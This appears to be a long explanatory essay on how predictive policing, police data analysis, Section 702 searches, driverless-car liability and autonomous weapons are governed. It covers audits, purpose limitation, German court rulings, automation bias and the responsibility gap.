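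Neither result shows whether police treated people equally. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues compared arrests in Los Angeles on days when police used the algorithm's predictions with arrests on days when they used an analyst's. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more unequal during the trial. It does not show that the arrests were fair, because both methods could share the same bias, and a feedback loop has little time to develop in a short trial.

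RAND compared the 426 people on the 2013 pilot version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List with similar people who were not on it. Those listed were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. RAND suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, a false positive on a list meant for prevention exposes an innocent person to investigation.

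The Markup, an American news organisation, checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software (later renamed Geolitica) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Deterrence is unlikely to explain the low rate, because the police said they rarely used the predictions. But any small area has little chance of a burglary on a given day, so a fair test would also compare the predictions with randomly chosen areas.

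These programs have ended, but police still use forecasts to direct patrols, usually under names that do not mention prediction. Chicago ended its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over its engineers and patents. SoundThinking sells patrol-planning software called ResourceRouter.

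### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Predictive policing tools are widespread in Britain. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports Amnesty's finding that at least 33 police forces had deployed them, 32 to predict places and 11 to predict people. Amnesty also says that the West Midlands system for predicting knife crime and serious violence was wrong eight times out of ten. A 20% success rate for a rare crime could still be far better than chance, but residents of wrongly flagged areas get extra police attention. The Justice Gap's coverage of Amnesty's research quotes a resident of a labelled hotspot, who said that officers arrive expecting the people there to be dangerous.

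In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry and eight other MPs proposed an amendment to ban automated predictions of who will offend, including predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour. Besides objecting to biased data, Berry argues that the tools violate privacy and the presumption of innocence, so a more accurate program would not satisfy her.

Police forces and ministers reply that crime is concentrated in certain places and that patrols are limited. Patrols in established hotspots do reduce crime, and the people they protect often live in the same poor neighbourhoods that critics worry about. This is a good argument for using data to direct patrols. It does not support scoring individuals or show that a complex forecast works better than a simple map of reported crime.

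The UK government sided with the police in its white paper of January 2026. It wants analysts to use "data that predicts hotspots" and plans a crime map for England and Wales, which will initially focus on knife crime and may include health and education data. It also promised a public register of police AI and a national centre to test such tools for accuracy and bias. The centre opened in June with £75 million over three years (*Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). Parliament is still examining the policy. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November and is accepting evidence until February 2027 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

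The United States has no national ban on predictive policing, though some cities have passed their own, starting with Santa Cruz, California, in 2020. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments turning to AI to draft reports and analyse evidence. Federal agencies have also taken up prediction. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Without access to the selection criteria, outsiders cannot check whether these stops fall more heavily on one ethnic group.

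EU law treats predictions about people differently from predictions about places. The AI Act bans predicting crime solely from profiles of people, but this ban generally does not cover place-based forecasts. A separate directive on police data prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The directive applies to person-based tools even if they also use other information, but street-level forecasts may not count as profiling.

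### Removing race from the data, auditing or banning

The simplest remedy is to remove race and other protected attributes from a program's inputs. This prevents the most obvious direct discrimination but does little about indirect discrimination. PredPol uses no information about residents, yet in the Oakland simulation it sent police disproportionately to Black people. Postcodes can stand in for race. More than 30 British organisations warned of this in 2025 in response to a bill, since passed, that loosens the limits on fully automated police decisions when no sensitive data are involved. Removing race from every record also makes it impossible to measure error rates by group, so designers should exclude race from the scoring but keep it available to auditors.

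Auditing can detect what removal misses if someone has chosen the measure in advance. Otherwise, a police force could report equal PPV while its critics report unequal false positive rates, as happened with COMPAS. For maps, *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, a study of Chicago, counts errors in both directions, because predicting too much crime may lead to over-policing and predicting too little may leave residents without protection. Audits should be repeated, since the Baltimore result suggests that a program that looks fairer than hot spots policing at launch could become less fair later. Audits also need consequences, and *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for independent tests before and during use, a regulator, and a ban on any system found to be discriminatory.

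A complete ban is the surest way to stop a harmful program, but officers would still choose where to patrol, probably using the same records. Auditing place-based tools and requiring their forecasts to use only crimes reported by residents therefore seems better. Crimes that officers find on patrol would then no longer feed directly into the forecasts that guide patrols, although some communities report less crime because they distrust the police.

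The case for a ban is much stronger for person-based tools that lead to stops, surveillance or arrest. Their mistakes affect identifiable people, the equation means those mistakes cannot be shared equally in every sense, and Chicago's list brought no measurable protection. A program that only offers help, such as a place on a job scheme, is easier to defend because somebody flagged by mistake can decline it, but the police must be unable to use its list for anything else.

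## Limits on who may search which data and for what purpose

Purpose limitation is the norm that an authority needs legal grounds to use data gathered for one purpose for another. For example, a list of people the police want to help is safe for those people only if officers cannot also use it to find suspects. Some officers in Chicago may have used such a list to find suspects.

Purpose limitation restricts the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, which makes it different from secrecy, consent and data security. Suppose a woman who witnessed a burglary gives a detective her phone number, and the detective later looks it up in the police computer to ask her out. This violates purpose limitation even though the number is not secret, since her friends and her bank have it. The rule doesn't depend on her consent either, because it would still apply if the law had compelled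 her to give the number. Data security keeps outsiders out of the police computer, but it does not prevent this misuse because the detective has a valid password.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a more general account, called contextual integrity, in 2004. On this view, people who share information accept that others may pass it on, but expect them to do so in ways that suit the setting in which it was shared. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on.

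Suppose a counter-terrorism unit later asks the burglary squad for the witness's number:

| | Original flow | Later flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the witness | the burglary squad |
| Recipient | a burglary detective | the counter-terrorism unit |
| Person it is about | the witness | the witness |
| Type of information | phone number | phone number |
| Terms | for contact about the burglary | for use in a terrorism inquiry |

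A privacy rule that considers only whose data it is and how sensitive it is would treat the two flows alike.

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of this account in formal logic. In its model, people in particular roles send each other messages that contain information about somebody. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it meets the conditions set by every negative norm. The norms are written in temporal logic, like the traffic rules, because the conditions can concern earlier or later events.

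The slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* illustrate this with an American financial privacy law. A bank that shares a customer's private data with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer, either before or afterwards. In simplified form:

always ((the bank sends an unaffiliated company the customer's private data) → (the bank has notified the customer or eventually will))

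If the law required notice beforehand, a program could block the transfer until the bank had notified the customer. A program cannot enforce a requirement to give notice "eventually" in this way. It cannot even establish a violation, because a bank that has not yet notified the customer might still do so tomorrow. Engineers therefore need someone with authority to set a deadline.

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) translated users' privacy expectations, rather than statutes, into rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, so that software could check whether a flow of information was appropriate. This method can encode unwritten social norms, but what people expect of the police may differ from what the law allows.

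### The witness's number in a terrorism inquiry

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), a judgment on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg, sets out a detailed constitutional test for the later flow. An authority may reuse data as a lead without fresh grounds for suspicion if it is performing the same task and protecting the same legal interests as when it collected the data. The burglary squad could therefore use the number in another burglary case.

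Using a burglary witness's phone number in a terrorism inquiry changes the purpose for which it was collected. A law must permit that change, and the number must provide a specific basis for further investigation. It probably does if it appears in a terrorism suspect's call records, but not if a counter-terrorism unit wants every burglary witness's number in case one turns out to be interesting.

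The requirements become stricter if the police originally obtained the number by intrusive means. The court then asks whether they could lawfully collect it again for the new purpose by a comparably intrusive method, a test called hypothetical recollection:

| How the police got the number | What the terrorism inquiry needs |
|---|---|
| The witness gave it to them | a law permitting the new use, and a specific lead |
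| They tapped a burglar's phone | also a crime or threat serious enough to justify a comparable phone tap |
| They bugged a private home | an acute danger, or at least a sufficiently identifiable one |

An engineer could write the first row as a negative norm:

always ((the burglary squad sends the counter-terrorism unit a witness's number) → (an officer has already recorded a specific lead involving that witness))

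A program can check whether an officer has recorded a lead, but not whether the lead is genuine.

### What each control prevents

Five common controls enforce such limits, and they differ in how much they prevent:

| Control | What it prevents | What it only records or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based access | opening records outside an officer's assigned purposes | misuse within an assigned purpose |
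| Required justification | searching without giving a reason | whether the reason is true |
| Masking identities | learning a person's name before the case meets a set threshold | the collection and analysis of the data |
| Emergency override | nothing, since it lifts a block | who lifted the block, when and why |
| Tamper-evident log | nothing at the time of the search | each logged search, and any later change to its entry |

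Purpose-based access compares a label on the data with the purpose for which an officer has logged in, so it fails if the labels are missing. In the German case, the law required labels, with exemptions, but everyone who addressed the point at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling data in practice. Without labels, the software cannot distinguish a number that a witness volunteered from one that came from a phone tap.

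The NSA masks Americans' identities in many of its intelligence reports, and other agencies can ask it to reveal them. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts 24,487 identities revealed on request in 2025, compared with 12,873 in 2024. The office attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. Masking fails when the remaining details identify the person, as they almost certainly would in a record of a bureau chief in Islamabad who had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

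An emergency override would let a police officer open blocked records immediately and explain afterwards, for example when searching for a kidnapped child. Hospitals have a similar override, often called "break the glass", so that a doctor can open an unconscious patient's file. The override is only a safeguard if somebody reviews every use and officers expect consequences for abuse. If officers use it every day, either the ordinary rules are too strict or the review is too weak.

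A tamper-evident log links its entries by means of a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hash of entry 3 = H(entry 3, hash of entry 2)

If someone later edits a log entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry, and the mismatch continues through the rest of the log. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the agency should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body. Hashing cannot reveal a search that the system never logged.

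### Why linking databases is a separate intrusion

Hesse bought Palantir's analysis program Gotham in 2017 and called its version hessenDATA. It searched several police databases together. The state passed a law on such analysis in 2018, partly because a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU had exposed serious problems with the flow of information between police systems. By the December 2022 court hearing, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the program in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these were about preventing future crimes, and the rest were about existing dangers.

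One of the databases held the police's general case files, which cover people who report crimes, witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents, so it would include the burglary witness. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense because the police had documented something about them, a view under which purpose limitation excludes almost nobody.

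The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim of data analysis. But it held that automated analysis can be a separate intrusion on people's rights, even if the police obtained every record lawfully. Combining records can reveal what no single record does, such as a person's movements, habits and relationships. Purpose limitation developed when officers linked records by hand, which took so long that it limited how much they could find out. Software removes that limit, so the court concluded that purpose limitation may no longer be enough.

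The judgment therefore makes the permitted depth of analysis depend on the threat:

| Analysis | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Broad data or complex methods that can produce profiles of people | an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Data and methods that the law restricts enough to make the intrusion less serious | either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or the protection of especially important interests before such a danger exists |
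| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or that only identifies dangerous places | ordinary purpose limitation may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" requires facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved. A general belief that terrorists might be planning something does not qualify.

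The laws in Hesse and Hamburg let police analyse data to prevent crimes even when there was no identifiable danger, yet placed almost no limits on the data or methods they could use. The court struck down this part of Hamburg's law, which the police had never used. It let Hesse apply its version until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under stricter conditions, including a written explanation for each case. The powers to avert existing dangers remained in force because the complaints against them were inadmissible.

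Both states argued that the police did not use everything the laws allowed. The court replied that the seriousness of an intrusion depends on what the law permits, regardless of what the software can currently do. If the police are to analyse data before a danger is identifiable, the legislature must itself set the basic limits and explicitly exclude self-learning systems. Disabling a function in the software therefore does not satisfy the court, because the police could lawfully switch it back on. Legal limits also need technical safeguards, as the missing labels showed.

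### German law since the judgment

The judgment led to more legislation on police data analysis. The day it was issued, Bavaria's interior minister announced plans for a legal basis for VeRA, the state's own Palantir system (Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023)). *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation since then and notes that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026) reports that police in several states were using automated analysis by the end of August 2026, and that bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police. Rohrbach objects that the bills do not stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects.

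Choosing which databases the software may use is one of the main ways to reduce the intrusion. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the court explained at length. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently merging the data is a serious intrusion even before anyone searches it. The merged pool includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders, and Botta considers the laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits or minimum conditions for storing people's data in it.

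This argument seems strong for the burglary witness. A search that doesn't match her number may hardly affect her, and the court accepted that a quick non-match reduces the intrusion. But if her number stays in the pool for years, every later search can find it, including searches for purposes nobody had in mind when she gave it.

Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, see a danger in efficiency itself, because the bureaucratic hurdles that Palantir's software removes also serve as a control. For example, an officer who has to ask another department for a file must explain why, and a colleague can refuse. If officers had to justify each search in the software, they would again have to explain themselves, but someone could refuse the search only if it also needed approval.

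The new laws also prepare the way for more AI. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, notes that such analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and that many questions about their constitutional limits remain open.

### Searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When an American writes to one of these foreigners, the agency collects that message too. The FBI can then search part of the collection for a particular American, although the government gathered the data to learn about foreigners. These searches are the most contested part of the programme. The Record reports that the FBI searched the data for defendants in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, people involved in the 2020 protests over George Floyd's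 murder, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

The FBI changed its procedures in 2021 and 2022. Its search systems had included Section 702 data by default, and agents now had to select it deliberately. A 2024 law then wrote several of the FBI's own reforms into statute and largely ended searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crime. The number of searches for Americans fell dramatically:

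| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Compliance with the rules also improved. An FBI audit after the first changes found that 96% of searches complied, which HSToday describes as a 14% improvement on the audit before them. If this means percentage points, the earlier rate was 82%. Three figures published after the 2024 law are higher still:

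- 98.6%, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), which reports the findings of the Justice Department's inspector general;
- 98.5%, from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, as reported by Reason (2026);
- 98.9%, in the government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

The drop in the number of searches probably matters more than the drop in the error rate. An 18% error rate on 2021's searches would mean more than 500,000 violations, while a 1.1% rate on 2025's searches means about 80. The comparison is rough because the early audits covered a different set of searches.

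For years, the FBI made many improper searches. After the 2024 law, it let only lawyers approve searches for information about Americans, and compliance improved. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), found that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. It also records that the FBI later considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve some of these searches, but decided against this for the time being.

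According to the fact sheet, officials now review every FBI search for an American, and agents involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data until a further review. This is much better than relying on agents to report their own violations. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the FBI relies on self-reporting for a different activity, preliminary inquiries called assessments, and that the FBI thinks this undercounts violations.

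The oversight board worries that the controls have also made agents reluctant to run proper searches. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, partly because information is published so late. The government's compliance assessment for June to November 2022 became public only in July 2025 (ODNI (2025)).

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In July, Congress was in no hurry to renew it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew it before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do this through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden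 and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted a warrant requirement. A judge would then assess the FBI's reason for a search beforehand, whereas government officials now review it internally.

### Faked purposes and searches without a search term

Critics can object that anyone can invent a purpose. A detective who wants the witness's number for private reasons can type "burglary follow-up", and the software will accept it. A language model could write a convincing justification for every search.

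Requiring details makes it harder to lie about the purpose of a search. If the detective has to enter a case number, the software can check that the case is open, that he is assigned to it and that the witness appears in it. An auditor can then ask what he did with the number he looked up. These checks would catch many searches made for private reasons, but not one by the detective who is handling the burglary. They also do little when a whole unit shares a bad purpose, because colleagues will approve each other's reasons. That is a good reason to require outside approval for the most intrusive searches.

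The American figures suggest that procedures can change behaviour even though people can lie. But the change to the default setting explains part of the fall. Also, an audit that checks whether a written reason meets the standard may not detect a false reason that is well written.

Most controls assume that each search is a separate event in which a person enters a name and the system logs it. A language model lets an analyst search people's data without naming anyone. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a thousand case files and then asks, "Who here seems to have unexplained contacts abroad?" The model examines everyone in the files, including, say, a witness to a burglary. If the log contains only the analyst's question, it doesn't show whose data the model used.

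The FBI has already had a simpler version of this dispute, over a drop-down menu that let agents narrow their search results to particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. According to Reason, officials did not at first treat using the menu as a separate search, but the Justice Department concluded that it should count as one, and the FBI now records it. The case also shows that compliance rates leave out anything officials do not yet count as a search.

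One reply is to define the regulated act by what happens to the data. German law already does this by treating any automated analysis of a person's data as affecting that person's rights, whether or not an officer entered a name. The Federal Constitutional Court also treats open-ended searches as more serious than searches based on known facts. The analyst's question about contacts abroad would therefore need stronger grounds than a search for one suspect's number.

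Engineers can enforce these limits by restricting which records the model can retrieve and logging each one it opens. If an analyst is working on a terrorism case, the system would withhold burglary files unless somebody had recorded a specific lead. This works only if the files are labelled reliably. It also fails if developers have trained the model on the files, because the model may then use a witness's data in its answers without opening her record.

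Logging every record a model opens could also produce more entries than officials can review. They can review all 7,413 of the FBI's searches in a year, but if a model opened 1,000 records for each of 7,413 questions, the log would have more than seven million entries. Reviewers would have to rely on samples or other software, so limits on what the model can open matter more than a complete record of what it opened.

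## Who sets the norms and who answers for a breach

When a Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin in January 2026, Texas had written the rule, Waymo's engineers had built it into the software, and a remote assistant in Michigan had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off. "Who is responsible?" is therefore really four questions, and the answers differ between fields:

| | Driverless taxi in California | Targeting software in the US forces | Passenger screening in the EU |
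|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm | the state and its cities | countries by treaty, the Pentagon by directive and orders | the EU legislature, as its court reads the law |
| Who turns it into software | the manufacturer | contractors such as Palantir | passenger information units and their suppliers |
| Who supervises the system | remote assistants and the state regulator | officers who approve strikes | officials who review each match |
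| Who is liable | mostly the company | the country, and individuals who commit crimes | mostly the state |

The division causes trouble when each party can plausibly blame another. An engineer can say that the law was vague, an officer that the software was approved, and a manufacturer that the officer made the decision.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem, in which nobody is to blame at all. Andreas Matthias argued this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs:

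1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its designers nor its users control or foresee its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot be blamed either.
4. So nobody is to blame for the harm such an act causes.
5. In war, somebody must be answerable for every killing.
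6. So armies should not use such machines to kill.

Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the weapon itself. The programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander does not choose its targets, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares using such a weapon to sending child soldiers into battle, since commanders cannot fully control children and it would be wrong to hold the children fully responsible. Matthias stops at the fourth step and leaves society to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the responsibility gap.

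The school bus recall seems to fit the second premise, because presumably no engineer wanted or expected the change to the prediction software to send cars past stopped buses.

One reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, observes that today's weapons are still tools, and that whoever switched one on is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It also gives the standard objection that it may be unfair to blame that person for something the weapon did unpredictably.

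Whether it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a breach depends on how much they had to foresee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that under negligence law the *kind* of harm must have been foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about. Waymo could not have foreseen which bus its cars would pass, but it could have foreseen that a change to the prediction software might affect how they behaved near school buses, and it could have tested for this. Courts are also reluctant to accept that software acts on its own account. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

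The second premise may therefore be true of particular acts, but blame does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular act. A gap remains when a company has taken every reasonable precaution and a rare fault still kills somebody. Nobody is to blame in that case, but the same is true when a tyre bursts on a well-maintained lorry.

The second premise is most plausible for machines that keep learning during use. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that such a weapon could almost certainly not pass the testing armies must complete before fielding it. If they are right, the argument that uses this premise works best against weapons that are already impermissible on other grounds. A weapon with fixed software can still surprise its users in situations unlike its training data, but testers can at least measure how often it does.

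The other main reply is that liability need not rest on blame. Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi would not have to prove that an engineer was careless. This solves the problem of compensation and gives companies a reason to make their cars safer. The legal scholar John Danaher argued in 2016 that strict liability still leaves a "retribution gap", because people who have lost a relative often want somebody to be punished, and an insurance payment does not punish anyone.

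On the roads this seems tolerable, because most fatal crashes are accidents anyway. The objection is more serious in war, where criminal law is supposed to deter people from unlawful killing. But human soldiers leave such gaps too. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States prosecuted nobody. In 1996 it agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. So the argument does not show that autonomous weapons create a new kind of gap, though they could make an existing one much wider.

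### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want to prevent the gap by requiring meaningful human control, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the best-known definition in 2018. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on.
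- **Tracing:** at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose an officer approves a strike with one click after seeing a target's name and a score. A human is "in the loop", but the tracing condition is not met if the officer does not know how the system produced the score or how often it is wrong. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles without human approval could meet both conditions if the captain understands it, switches it on only when needed, and knows that it does not target airliners.

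The definition explains why a click is not enough, but it is hard to test. An inspector can check whether an officer has completed a training course, but it is much harder to check whether the officer understands how the weapon behaves.

### Companies as drivers

Governments are making companies answer for how their driverless cars drive. For years, California police could ticket a parked driverless car but not a moving one, because a traffic ticket needs a driver. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks traffic law, for example by running a red light or entering an emergency scene. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car endangered somebody (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). The DMV can then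 restrict the size of the fleet, or where, when and how fast it may drive.

Under the same rules, emergency workers must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes.

The notices are too new for their effect to be clear. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, but this doesn't show that the notices work. The DMV could restrict companies before the notices existed, and in 2023 it suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise.

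The longer record of parking tickets suggests that small fines do not change much. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026. The weekly rate rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026, though the fleet was growing, so the cars may not have been parking any worse. Waymo says it is working on the problem, but 577 of the tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39, which an engineer could presumably have removed from the list of places to stop.

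The fines average about $115. At the 2026 rate they cost roughly $17,000 a week, or under five cents for each of the 357,000 weekly rides Waymo's cars gave in California in September. A company can treat such penalties as a price and pay them indefinitely. Restricting its fleet is a much stronger incentive, because that reduces revenue, and the loss grows with the company.

Britain has gone further by naming the responsible company in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer. The company vouches for the vehicle's safety and answers to the regulator for how it drives. If the vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence, though they must still take over when the vehicle issues a valid request. The regulator can fine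 the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information or gives false information.

Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist can therefore be paid without having to find out whether the camera, the map or the planner failed.

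This is the clearest answer to the responsibility gap in any of the three fields, but nobody has tried it yet because most of the Act is not in force.

### Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

In policing, the law relies mainly on a person who checks the software's output, as it does for matches in European passenger data. This makes sense only if the checks catch errors. Psychologists have found that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. People act on wrong advice and miss problems that the software does not flag.

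In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to report a problem, students with the computer missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without one. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

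Face recognition is closer to police work. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people whether the person in a photograph also appeared in a list of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. For photographs of adults, people got more than half the answers wrong. Routine experience apparently doesn't help, since passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

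Police officers also follow software's advice selectively. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch officers recommendations from an imaginary AI system. The officers tended to trust and follow advice that agreed with their own judgement, and explaining the advice made no difference. But if an officer and a program share a bias, perhaps because the program was trained on earlier arrests, the officer will approve the errors that bias causes.

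Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something similar in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), where members of the public estimated the risk that American defendants would offend or miss court if released before trial. People who saw a program's risk score made less accurate predictions than the program alone, and could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the program's were. The scores also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were online volunteers rather than judges, so the size of the effect may differ in court.

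Human review may still be useful. German officials rejected more than half of the passenger matches they reviewed, but that rate does not show how many wrong matches they confirmed. Agencies could measure this by inserting known false matches, just as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Agencies could also have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the software's result.

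Liability gives police forces a reason to change how they use face recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after the software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on face recognition.

### Weapons law and Directive 3000.09

International humanitarian law binds countries and people, not weapons. On this view, which the United States and the Red Cross share, the commander must obey the rule of proportionality when deciding to use a drone, and it makes no sense to ask whether the drone has obeyed it. In 2019 the countries that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

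This keeps humans responsible, but it also makes the commander's duty depend on information that only engineers may have. Suppose a drone confuses ambulances with army trucks in heavy rain. A commander who knows this and launches it in a storm near a hospital may be committing a war crime, but one who was never told probably isn't. In that case nobody would go to prison, though the country that sent the drone may still owe compensation, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do.

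Article 36 of the same treaty is meant to find such faults earlier by requiring countries to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can assess an ordinary bomb by studying its blast, but to assess an autonomous weapon they have to judge how its software will behave in places where nobody has tested it, and a software update can make that judgement out of date. Few countries are known to carry out these reviews regularly, and they seldom publish them.

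The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, adds requirements for autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

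Senior officials must review such a weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that tests have been realistic and that the weapon will stay within the limits its commander sets. Any later change to the software requires new tests. Some weapons, such as supervised guns that defend ships and bases, are exempt from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

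Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt from senior review. If software proposes a target and the operator accepts it within seconds, the operator has formally selected it. Automation bias could therefore allow a weapon classed as semi-autonomous to operate almost autonomously in practice without that review.

The definitions are a weak point for other reasons too. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that they need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Lundgren and Wood note that the American definition is broad enough to include landmines. Britain's former definition was so narrow that a norm using it would restrict almost nothing. It covered only systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which let the government declare that it had no fully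 autonomous weapons.

The directive is also only the Pentagon's own policy. A future defence secretary could change it without asking Congress, and breaking it does not in itself violate international law.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have met in Geneva for 13 years to discuss international rules for autonomous weapons, under a convention on conventional weapons with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to start developing such rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

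More than 100 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. ICRC (2026) regrets that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the rest, for example by restricting where and how long they operate.

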